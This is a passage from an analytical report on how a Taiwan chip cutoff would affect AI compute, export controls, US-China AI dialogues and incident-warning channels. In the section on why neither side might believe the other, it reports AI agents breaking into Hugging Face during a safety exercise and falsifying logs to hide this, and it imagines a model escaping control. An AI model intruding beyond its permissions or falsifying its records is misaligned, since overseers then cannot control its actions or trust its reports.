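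The fourth row may be the most realistic for the first year of a long blockade, because of the packaging problem in Arizona. The last row could describe a severe quarantine. With 10% wear, the world's compute would shrink if more than about 93% of the additions stopped.

The second row also amounts to a delay. In the crisis year, the stock of compute grows only as much as it normally would in about two months, so the world ends the year about ten months behind trend. If the surviving plants kept producing at the same low rate for a second year, the gap would widen, and installed compute would be about a fifth of its trend level.

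The first weeks would be easier than these figures imply, because some chips would already have left Taiwan. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip that analysts use as a unit. If installation took three months, the equivalent of perhaps 16 million H100s was running (Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026)). Installing the rest, which sat in warehouses and half-finished data centres, could have raised working compute by a quarter without any new production. Some data centre operators now install chips within weeks, which makes this reserve smaller.

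Counts of raw computing power may also understate the loss for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the capacity to run such agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute. Its measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, both of which are much better in newer hardware. Labs that could not replace their old chips would miss those gains.

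### Recovery time and economic loss

Estimates of how long a recovery would take vary greatly. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report's estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a discussion in which world microprocessor production falls to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 20-month estimate is how long competitors would need to reach TSMC's level of technology, while the 15-year estimate is how long the whole industry would need to recover its output after losing factories, suppliers and trained workers. AI chips would recover sooner than the industry as a whole because they would get priority at the remaining plants. The 15-year estimate also predates TSMC's production in Arizona, so it now looks too pessimistic for AI. But 20 months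 looks optimistic for a return to full supply after a war, since a competitor that had matched TSMC's methods would still have to build enough factories.

In the same model, if the flow of new AI chips fell by 90% and stayed there for 20 months, installed compute would grow by about a quarter instead of more than fourfold. It would then be roughly 17 months behind the trend, not counting any delay in rebuilding.

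Estimates of the economic damage also depend on the scenario. In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics put the first-year cost of a US–China war over Taiwan at about $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world output (Insurance Journal, 2026). This was the worst of its five scenarios, which ranged from war to rapprochement. The estimate covers far more than chips. An earlier version from January 2024 modelled how a chip shortage would affect the industries that use chips, then added trade barriers to represent sanctions and export controls (The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*).

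According to Jacobs, a narrower 2022 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast an 11% fall in US output if Taiwanese chips stopped arriving. The association represents American chip companies, which were then seeking subsidies for domestic factories. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose government also wants production to move to the United States, spoke in January 2026 of "an economic apocalypse". But Bloomberg had no such stake, and its estimate is in the same range.

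An economic slump would add to the hardware shortage. Spending on AI data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 and consumed most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. In a deep recession, those companies might not place large orders even after chips became available. Governments could provide the money if they considered AI vital to the war, so the slump's effect is harder to predict than the physical shortage.

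### Who would lose less

The United States would start with a large lead over China in AI compute. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself (Epoch AI's *AI chips*). A blockade wouldn't move existing chips, so this seven-to-one ratio would still hold on the first day.

If a crisis stopped all chip production in Taiwan while Huawei kept producing, the balance of AI compute would shift towards China, but only slightly. Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the world's existing stock were 100 units, the US would have 72 and China 10. In a normal year the world would add about 150 units, around 90 of them from Nvidia if its share of new chips matched its share of the existing stock. Huawei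 would add less than 4. After a year without Taiwanese production, China would have about 14 units and the US would still have about 72, so the US lead would shrink from about seven to one to about five to one.

This calculation leaves out China's smaller chipmakers and any growth in Huawei's output. It also leaves out Huawei's dependence on foreign memory. Epoch AI thinks that without this memory, Huawei's output could be only around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

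China would lose its imports as well. Washington and Beijing have both approved sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful Nvidia chip eligible for export to China, and TSMC makes it. A war would end those sales, and smuggling would shrink along with the supply. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025 (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of China's total compute. Epoch AI notes that these figures exclude computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which they would probably lose too. Even in peacetime, smuggling looked unlikely to bring in the millions of chips needed to close the gap with the big American cloud companies (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*).

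Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the US economy. This is compatible with Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument that a stoppage would now hurt the United States more, relative to China, than it once did. Epoch AI's estimate covers all kinds of chips across the whole economy, while Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are concerned with the race for advanced AI and how the balance is changing.

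*High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* argues that if China frees itself from Taiwanese manufacturing much faster than the US does, any disruption there will leave the US far more vulnerable. Based on the figures for 2026, China is far from that point in AI chips. It could still gain from a cutoff if its leaders cared mainly about stopping the American lead from growing, because the US would lose far more units of compute than China would in a year without new chips.

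All this assumes that the fighting doesn't reach chip plants or data centres in either country. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that if the two sides sabotaged each other's plants, both might stop making chips, and the larger American stock could then put the United States ahead.

### Would a cutoff buy time for safety?

Some people who worry about advanced AI might see one benefit in a chip cutoff. Training larger models takes more compute, so a world with half as much compute should reach dangerous capabilities later. That would give researchers more time to learn how to control AI systems and governments more time to agree on rules. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says a conflict would almost certainly slow AI progress, and that mutual sabotage could delay human-level AI significantly.

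However, the delay at the frontier could be much shorter than the delay in total compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied developers probably used less than half. The rest ran smaller AI companies' models, advertising systems and other uses. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year. If OpenAI and Anthropic could double their share by taking over other users' chips, either by outbidding them or with a government's help, they could keep up that pace for six months without new chips. Raising their share to 80% could in principle sustain that pace for a year, but would displace almost everyone else.

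Labs can also make progress with the compute they already have. Epoch AI expects companies to keep researching and training new models even if their compute stops growing. That would leave less for customers, whose demand already seemed to be growing much faster than supply in May 2026. A lab that believed there was a national emergency could turn customers away and use most of its chips for research.

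It is also uncertain whether anyone would use the extra time for safety. Safety researchers need chips for their experiments and would compete for them with teams that promised a military advantage.

The slowdown could also end abruptly. When chip production resumed, labs that had spent a year finding more efficient methods would apply them to a sudden increase in hardware. Progress might then be faster than before, with less warning and after trust between the two governments had broken down. A chip shortage would probably delay the most capable systems by months, or by a year or more after a long war, but it's a poor substitute for a pause that governments have planned and can verify.

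### What would happen to chip-based governance

Export controls depend on the small number of companies and countries that can make advanced chips. A long halt in Taiwan's chip production would weaken the controls even if every other government kept cooperating.

A crisis would leave few new chips for sale, so controls on sales would apply to few chips. Shortages would also raise prices and make smuggling more profitable, and smuggling is already hard to stop. Epoch AI found trade records consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia alone. Governments would rush to pay for new factories at home. If they succeeded, regulators would eventually have more producers to watch, some in countries that don't share American aims.

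Scattered production might not matter much if most of it stayed among allies. The most likely locations are the US, Japan, South Korea and Europe. Many of the relevant countries already belong to Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure the AI supply chain and had 14 members by April 2026, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The main uncertainty is whether they would keep enforcing the same rules when each was short of chips.

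Armed forces would claim part of the remaining supply, since they need advanced chips for weapons and communications as well as for AI. They don't publish what they have, so any count of the world's AI compute would become less reliable as more of it moved into secret facilities.

Chip access could also become part of a settlement. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan or takes some outlying islands to win concessions without a full invasion. The US then agrees to loosen export controls, or even gives China access to TSMC's or ASML's technology. American leaders who didn't expect much from advanced AI might see this as a small concession for peace, and might even welcome the new market. The approval of H200 sales shows that both governments already treat chip access as adjustable. A concession made to end a blockade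 would be harder to take back, because Beijing could threaten to resume the blockade.

A crisis would also slow the spread of chip-based verification. The hardware proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* has to be in the chips before it can show what they are doing. In normal times, installed compute doubles about every nine months, so chips less than a year old make up about 60% of it. If factories started building verification into every chip today, most of the world's compute would have it within a year. If a crisis stopped 90% of additions, only about 13% would have it after a year, and a rival could do a great deal with the other 87%.

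A cutoff would help verification in one respect, because an accurate list of existing chips would stay accurate if almost no new ones were appearing. Much of the list would be easy to compile, since five American companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Neither government could secretly build a huge new data centre without taking chips from somewhere else. But this would help only if inspectors could enter data centres in both countries during or just after a military confrontation, on terms both governments accepted.

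### What stockpiles and new plants would change

Mint notes that there is no chip reserve comparable to the world's oil reserves. When the Strait of Hormuz closed in 2026, the International Energy Agency could release 400 million barrels of oil to cushion the shock.

A six-month reserve of finished AI chips would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, because at the current rate of growth, six months of additions equal nearly 60% of all the AI chips already in use. Newer chips would soon outclass the reserve, and companies would have to leave the stored chips idle at a time when they can't get enough compute. The money would be better spent on storing what keeps chip factories running, such as gas, helium, chemicals and spare parts. Taiwan needs these most, but the plants in Arizona, South Korea and Japan need them too. For some materials, the only lasting solution is to develop a new source,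 which takes years. Japan has worked for about 15 years to reduce its reliance on Chinese rare earths, according to the Stimson Center.

Among new plants, those for packaging in Arizona would help soonest. Once packaging works at scale there, the wafers that TSMC already makes in Arizona can become finished chips without crossing the Pacific. In the stock-and-flow example, keeping perhaps a tenth of additions instead of losing them all would let the stock grow slightly to 105 units rather than shrink to 90.

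Larger gains would take years. The Trump administration wants domestic production to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of its term. If production reached that level, and the packaging and memory were also available, the American stock could grow from 100 to about 151 in a year without Taiwanese supply. Taiwanese officials have said it is impossible to move 40% of Taiwan's chip capacity to the US, and the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that new American plants will make a meaningful difference before AI competition with China reaches a decisive stage.

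These investments would both help and hurt AI safety. A working supply chain outside Taiwan would let the US and its allies keep deciding who gets new chips, and they could build verification into those chips. But it would also let American labs keep scaling up through a crisis, when their reasons for caution might be weakest.

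## What a crisis would do to official US–China talks on AI

Chip inspections and an agreed pause in AI development would both depend on talks between the American and Chinese governments. Official talks on AI are still at an early stage, and the two governments have often called off talks during disputes.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to US technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round while Joe Biden was president. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set no rules for checking compliance.

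Trump and Xi agreed on the importance of AI safety measures when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. China put Taiwan at the centre of the summit. Before Trump had left the building, Chinese state media were reporting Xi's warning that mishandling the issue could lead to conflict.

Officials followed up in September with a dialogue on AI in the United States. It was part of the two countries' regular trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site UDN. The Council on Foreign Relations counted this as the first official dialogue on AI, although the Geneva meeting came two years earlier. The mistake is understandable, since different ministries were now in charge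 and little of the Geneva effort had survived the change of president.

On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. The American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promises the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese version uses "AI" and promises it "in" November. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026)). But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that they signed no formal AI agreement.

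When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He also urged the US to avoid major disruption over Taiwan. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, again without giving details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

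It is unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. UDN gave the date as the 27th, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary published three days before that date, still described the meeting as due that month. By early December neither government appeared to have confirmed it. A short delay would mean little, because UDN also reports that the two sides had originally agreed to meet in the fourth quarter.

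A crisis at the end of 2026 would therefore threaten a dialogue that had met once or twice, a warning channel that was still mostly a plan, and two promises about human control that nobody can verify. The greater loss would be the agreements these talks might eventually produce, though Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

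### Suspension as a sanction

A government that wants to punish another has few mild options. Economic sanctions hurt its own companies, and sending warships risks a clash. Calling off a meeting does it almost no harm, makes the news the same day, and can be undone by setting a new date. It also protects leaders from being accused at home of carrying on as normal with a hostile power.

Suspending talks works best as a sanction when the other side wants them more. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks and cooperation against illegal drugs, both of which mattered a great deal to Washington, but left trade talks alone. By this logic, AI talks are safest when both governments want them. Both seemed to in autumn 2026, when a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway'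 for global governance*) and Trump was promoting his guardrails. If Chinese leaders came to believe that Americans were more worried about an AI disaster than they themselves were, they would be tempted to suspend the dialogue.

### Five suspensions

The table covers five cases since 1999 in which one or both governments broke off contacts. The times run from the event to the first meeting or call of the same kind.

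| Event | What stopped | What continued | Time to resume | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, May 1999 | China halted senior military visits, arms-control consultations, the human rights dialogue and talks on joining the World Trade Organization (WTO) | Embassies, negotiations over compensation | WTO talks 4 months, military talks 8, arms control 14, human rights over 2 years | Beijing: a barbaric attack on Chinese sovereignty. Washington: a targeting mistake, for which it apologised |
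| Collision of a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter, April 2001 | The US halted most military exchanges | Diplomacy over the crew and aircraft, trade | Maritime safety talks 5 months, senior defence talks 20 | Beijing: the US plane caused the crash and the Chinese pilot's death. Washington: China flew dangerously and held the 24 crew for 11 days |
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate, drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants | Embassies, trade, meetings of foreign ministers | Climate 3 months, defence policy talks 17, regional commanders 25 | Beijing: the visit violated its sovereignty. Washington: Congress acts independently, US policy had not changed and China overreacted |
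| Chinese balloon over the US, February 2023 | The US postponed its secretary of state's trip to Beijing, and China refused a call from the US defence secretary | Contact between top diplomats, who met about two weeks later | The trip 4 months, defence chiefs 14 | Washington: a surveillance balloon had violated its airspace. Beijing: a civilian airship had drifted off course, and shooting it down was an overreaction |
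| US arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 | China suspended arms-control and non-proliferation consultations | Military talks, senior visits, a summit in November | Not before Biden left office in January 2025 | Beijing: the sales had ruined the atmosphere for talks. Washington: China was following Russia in making arms control depend on other disputes |

Both governments suspended talks as a tactic, but neither broke off all of them. Climate and WTO talks resumed within about four months. Defence and arms-control contacts usually took more than a year, long enough for the labs to release several generations of AI models. The nuclear consultations that China suspended in 2024 may be the closest parallel to a future negotiation over AI limits. More than two years later, in November 2026, a meeting of Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin produced only an agreement to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear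 risks, KJZZ reports.

The present AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, which China kept going when it cut off other talks in 2022. That link could protect the dialogue during a limited dispute. It would help less in a blockade, because Washington would probably respond with sanctions, and the officials who run the trade talks would then be conducting an economic war.

None of the five events closed a port or led to sustained fighting, so contacts could take longer to resume after a blockade. The list includes only events in which contacts broke off, so it shows how suspensions work but not how often a quarrel leads to one.

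### Crises that left talks standing or started new ones

Several recent US–China talks went ahead despite tensions. The Beijing summit took place five months after China's Justice Mission exercise around Taiwan in December 2025, and the Shenzhen meeting took place despite large Chinese drills in early November 2026. Chinese ministries objected when Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but Xi still met Trump and raised AI. In 2024, Biden and Xi made their statement on AI and nuclear weapons four months after China suspended arms-control talks.

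A Taiwan crisis once revived official contact between the United States and China. Their ambassadors began meeting in Geneva in 1955, but the meetings lapsed at the end of 1957. In September 1958, about three weeks after China began shelling the outlying island of Kinmen, the ambassadors met again in Warsaw. The talks settled very little, but they let each government explain itself to the other.

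American and Soviet leaders had to exchange written messages that took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. They agreed on a hotline the following June and in August signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. In May 1972 the US mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and President Nixon still went to Moscow that month and signed the first limits on strategic nuclear arms. But the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 had delayed the start of negotiations on those limits by more than a year.

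This evidence shows that crises can lead to more communication, but it offers limited reassurance about AI. The 1958 talks were about the crisis itself. In a Taiwan blockade, the presidents and their closest advisers would also need to discuss ceasefires and shipping, which would leave them less time for AI. The benefits of the Cuban crisis came months after the danger had passed, and they came because both leaders had been frightened by how close they had come to nuclear war. A Taiwan crisis might similarly advance AI talks if an AI system nearly caused a disaster during it. Otherwise, the fear would probably lead to new arrangements for ships and missiles.

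Both sides had also learned to expect pressures like the exercises and chip rules of 2025 and 2026, but a blockade would be new. It would very likely stop scheduled AI talks, so the illustrative 0.7 chance of failure used earlier looks too low for them.

### Why a warning channel could last longer

Each side in a negotiation has to give something up, and ending the talks denies the other side a benefit. A warning, by contrast, mainly helps the side that sends it. If an American company's AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese power company, Washington has a strong reason to tell Beijing that it was an accident before China responds. It can do so without a summit or a concession, and with very little trust between the two governments.

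The US and the Soviet Union kept up this kind of contact when negotiations failed. Soviet diplomats walked out of talks on medium-range missiles in November 1983, and nuclear arms negotiations did not resume until March 1985. In July 1984, the two governments still agreed to upgrade their hotline so that it could send maps and documents. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the US in 2023, it stopped sharing the treaty's data but said it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement. China gave the US some advance notice of a long-range missile test in September 2024, two months after it suspended arms-control consultations.

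The AI channel would need more preparation than these. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and they would probably need technical staff. Triolo expects one trigger for notification to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

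Triolo also thinks the channel could remain useful in periods of high tension if it protects sensitive information. That will be difficult, because a warning precise enough to be useful might reveal which networks the sender can see into or what its newest model can do. In peacetime a government might accept that risk, but during a blockade its intelligence agencies would have a stronger case for withholding the warning.

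### Why nobody might answer

The US and China agreed on a presidential hotline in 1998. When President Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin after the Belgrade bombing a year later, Jiang refused to speak with him for several days. After the 2001 collision, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing who could tell them about the crew. The two defence ministries had their own telephone link by 2008. Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that when Americans had tried a hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. In 2023, the Chinese side declined the US defence secretary's call about the balloon.

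Chinese officials may leave calls unanswered for several reasons, not all of which involve bad faith. They often lack the authority to respond until their leaders have settled on a position, which takes longest in a crisis. Refusing a call can also be a deliberate sign of anger. Some Chinese strategists argue that crisis hotlines make American forces more willing to operate close to China, much as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver to speed. They see leaving calls unanswered as a way to keep the Americans cautious.

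Neither government has fully explained in public how the new AI channel would work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear what kinds of incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

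Even if one government answered the other's call, it might not believe what it was told. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Suppose agents did something similar to a Chinese port during a blockade. The US government might not know for days whether the agents had acted alone, and a government that had ordered the attack would also claim that they had. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack. Each side would have more reason to believe the other if they had already used the channel for minor incidents and found each other's reports accurate.

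### What would be missed first

The lack of a working channel could matter within days. In a crisis, both countries would probably use more AI agents, including for cyber defence and intelligence work, and both would be more inclined to treat an intrusion as an attack. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. An incident line would be of little use then if its staff could reach only a trade official.

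A crisis would strain the promise of human involvement in military decisions almost as soon. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders might come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a human would have to approve every attack or only the operation as a whole. It adds that China's foreign ministry spoke generally of human control without mentioning military limits. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance. Officials could settle these questions in a few technical meetings, but probably not during a blockade.

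The two countries don't yet have a verification agreement, so a crisis would delay one. American and Soviet negotiators needed about two and a half years to reach their 1972 limits on strategic arms, which each side could check largely by satellite. AI limits would be harder to check because satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what its chips are doing. A 14-month break in talks, like the one after the Belgrade bombing, could leave the two sides without a tested way to verify limits when they needed one. Bessent had expected the new dialogue to start with a much easier task, exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Losing even this exchange would leave each government knowing less about how carefully the other's labs test their models.

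The lack of an agreed pause could do the most harm, though people would probably notice it last because nobody has come close to negotiating one. If a lab discovered that its newest model was escaping control, the US president might want to stop similar work in both countries. He would then need an answer within days from Chinese officials who had not discussed the terms and might suspect a trick to slow China down.

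### Keeping AI talks apart from Taiwan

The simplest proposal is for both governments to declare in advance that AI talks will continue whatever happens over Taiwan. Washington tried something similar with climate change. In September 2021 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the US climate envoy, John Kerry, that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis for long if the rest of the relationship was a desert. China suspended the climate talks eleven months later. Its leaders regard Taiwan as the most important issue between the two countries, and they would lose useful leverage by promising to exempt AI talks.

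The Council on Foreign Relations article takes the opposite approach, arguing that Washington should use its dependence on Taiwan's chip industry to make a business case to Beijing for stability there. This would protect the talks if it prevented a crisis, but would do little for them once one had begun.

Other proposals would make the talks less dependent on presidents. A California state senator, Jerry McNerney, suggested that his state could start building trust and rules with China while federal cooperation moved slowly, according to *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television. The idea has some appeal because California is home to several frontier labs, but a state can't conduct military diplomacy, and the federal government could stop its efforts in a national emergency. Beijing would like the United Nations to have a central role. International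 meetings give officials a place to talk when a visit would look like weakness. In February 2023, for example, the US secretary of state met Wang Yi, the Chinese Communist Party's top foreign affairs official, at a security conference in Munich two weeks after US forces shot down the balloon. But Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation", so his administration is unlikely to move the talks to the UN.

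A more modest approach would protect only the warning channel. 玉渊谭天 calls for rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and on what happens if it doesn't. Written duties would be harder to abandon quietly than a spoken understanding. Triolo suggests that technical staff could work through existing AI safety institutions, which would let them exchange routine reports without a minister's approval each time. Kelly and colleagues also argue for making a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Technicians tested the Washington–Moscow hotline every hour. Regular test messages on the AI channel would take little effort, and if one went unanswered, both governments could find out why before they needed the channel.

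## Whether contacts between scientists survive

If a blockade ended the official talks, scientists and former officials might be the only people from the two countries still discussing AI. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the AI scientists who met in Venice in 2024 with the scientists from East and West who began meeting in the 1950s to discuss nuclear weapons. Some of those Cold War contacts outlasted serious crises, but others stopped within weeks, sometimes because the scientists broke them off.

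### What unofficial dialogues can do

In *Arms Control Physics*, von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who took part in many exchanges with Soviet colleagues, writes that governments don't like to sponsor research on policies they haven't yet chosen, because the results might undermine objections they want to make later. Outside scientists can do this work without committing anyone. He gives missile defence as an example. In 1964 American scientists told Soviet ones that anti-missile systems would fail against a determined attacker and would speed up the arms race, and they proposed a treaty to limit them. Two senior Soviet scientists helped win over their government, and the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972.

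Governments can also send messages through unofficial contacts. Scientists had been meeting at the Pugwash Conferences since 1957. In 1967 Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, asked a French biologist he knew through Pugwash to help take an American offer on the bombing of North Vietnam to Hanoi. The effort collapsed that October, but it let Washington try out the offer before the president made it public.

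Technical facts don't always build trust. In 1958 American, British and Soviet experts agreed in Geneva on a network of stations to check a nuclear test ban. The Americans soon presented new data suggesting that the network was too small. The Soviets found it hard to believe that a government would change its position because of a scientific finding, and suspected a trick. These experts worked for their governments, but an AI scientist who reported that last year's testing method no longer worked could face the same suspicion.

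Dialogues need visas, money, official tolerance and participants whom leaders will listen to, and governments influence all of these. The yearly exchange of individual scientists between the US and Soviet academies fell from 167 person-months in each direction in the mid-1970s to 50 in the early 1980s. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) attributes the fall to budget cuts at the US agency that paid for the visits.

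### Contacts that lasted

The closest precedent for an unofficial dialogue during a blockade comes from the Cuban missile crisis. When President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba on 22 October 1962, prominent Americans and Soviets were meeting in Andover, Massachusetts, for one of the Dartmouth Conferences, and they decided to carry on. One of the Americans, the magazine editor Norman Cousins, later visited the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and carried messages between him and Kennedy about a nuclear test ban.

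Pugwash scientists had met in London a month before the Cuban missile crisis. Several Americans and Soviets there suggested checking a test ban with sealed automatic seismic stations, and Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. The treaty of August 1963 didn't cover underground tests, so it didn't need the stations. The two leaders settled the crisis itself through letters and their own envoys. The unofficial contacts were more useful in the months afterwards, when both leaders wanted ideas and messengers. Pugwash also met in France in September 1968, three weeks after Soviet tanks entered Prague, while official arms talks were on hold.

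The US National Academy of Sciences suspended most joint events with Soviet scientists to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 and the exile of the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov the following month. In May 1980, during this boycott, the academy still set up a committee on international security and arms control, and it then proposed talks to its Soviet counterpart.

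The Soviet side was much more official. In a top-secret resolution that December (CPSU Central Committee, *US and Soviet Academies of Science*, 1980), the Communist Party's Secretariat approved preliminary talks. It told the Soviet academy to clear its delegates and their instructions with the foreign ministry, then submit them to the party for confirmation. This control limited what the delegates could say, but it also meant that Soviet leaders would hear what the Americans said.

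The two groups held an exploratory meeting in June 1981 and their first substantive meeting in January 1982. Yevgeny Velikhov, who later led the Soviet group, recalled that they met twice a year and that 1983 was probably the most important time (Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997* (1997)). Official nuclear arms talks broke down that November. Von Hippel credits the scientists' discussions with helping to persuade Moscow to stop testing antisatellite weapons in August 1983, though Washington tested one of its own two years later. The groups had met 30 times by 2004, and the National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues* still lists the Russian dialogue as active.

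This is the best evidence that a dialogue can work while governments aren't talking. But the first exploratory meeting came 17 months after Sakharov's exile, and a new AI dialogue that took as long to set up would start after most crises had ended.

The seismic project of 1986 produced more visible results. Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and wanted the US to do the same. The Reagan administration's main public objection was that nobody could verify a ban. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to build three monitoring stations around each country's main test site. American scientists set up the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. The Soviet leadership formally endorsed the agreement the same day,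 in the CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations* (1986). A Soviet academy spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that no foreigners had ever been allowed so close to the test site.

The American government was less welcoming. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), Washington would let Soviet seismologists visit the Nevada sites only if they also watched a US nuclear test and a demonstration of an American measuring device. The seismologists declined, so they had to help choose the sites without seeing them. The project went ahead because it didn't need government money. NRDC put the project's first-year cost at $2.4 million, and private foundations quickly provided support.

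In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to cut off funds for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC says its project led to the vote. The project clearly weakened an argument against a test ban, but it didn't produce one. Congress dropped the measure that autumn, and the US kept testing until 1992. Von Hippel sees a larger effect on arms control generally, because the stations showed, before the two countries signed their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, that Moscow would accept monitoring on its own soil. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018) go further in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, arguing that the project broke a deadlock in the test-ban negotiations. Von Hippel helped organise the project, and Amramina and Pilipenko work at institutes connected with it, which is a reason to discount both judgements a little.

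The Kazakhstan example is also weaker evidence about crises than the academies' committee is, because US-Soviet relations were improving and Gorbachev had his own reasons for wanting Americans there.

### Exchanges that broke off

The US National Academy of Sciences' protest over the Soviet treatment of Sakharov began as a six-month suspension. Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980) reported that the academy's council voted 10 to 3 in February 1980 to halt joint seminars, workshops and new projects. The first event affected was a laser conference in Arizona, whose organisers had invited 20 Americans and 15 Soviets. In March, Physics Today noted that the US government had already deferred high-level scientific exchanges because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The academy let individual scientists decide about their own visits and exempted its arms-control talks.

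The suspension lasted until 1985 without freeing Sakharov. According to the National Research Council, the academy's leaders had by then realised that their contacts were too weak to help any persecuted scientist. They restored the programme while Sakharov was still in exile, and Gorbachev let him return to Moscow in December 1986. A Taiwan crisis could provoke a similar boycott. If Chinese forces were killing civilians in Taiwan, many American researchers would refuse to speak at the same events as colleagues from Chinese state universities, even if their own government allowed it.

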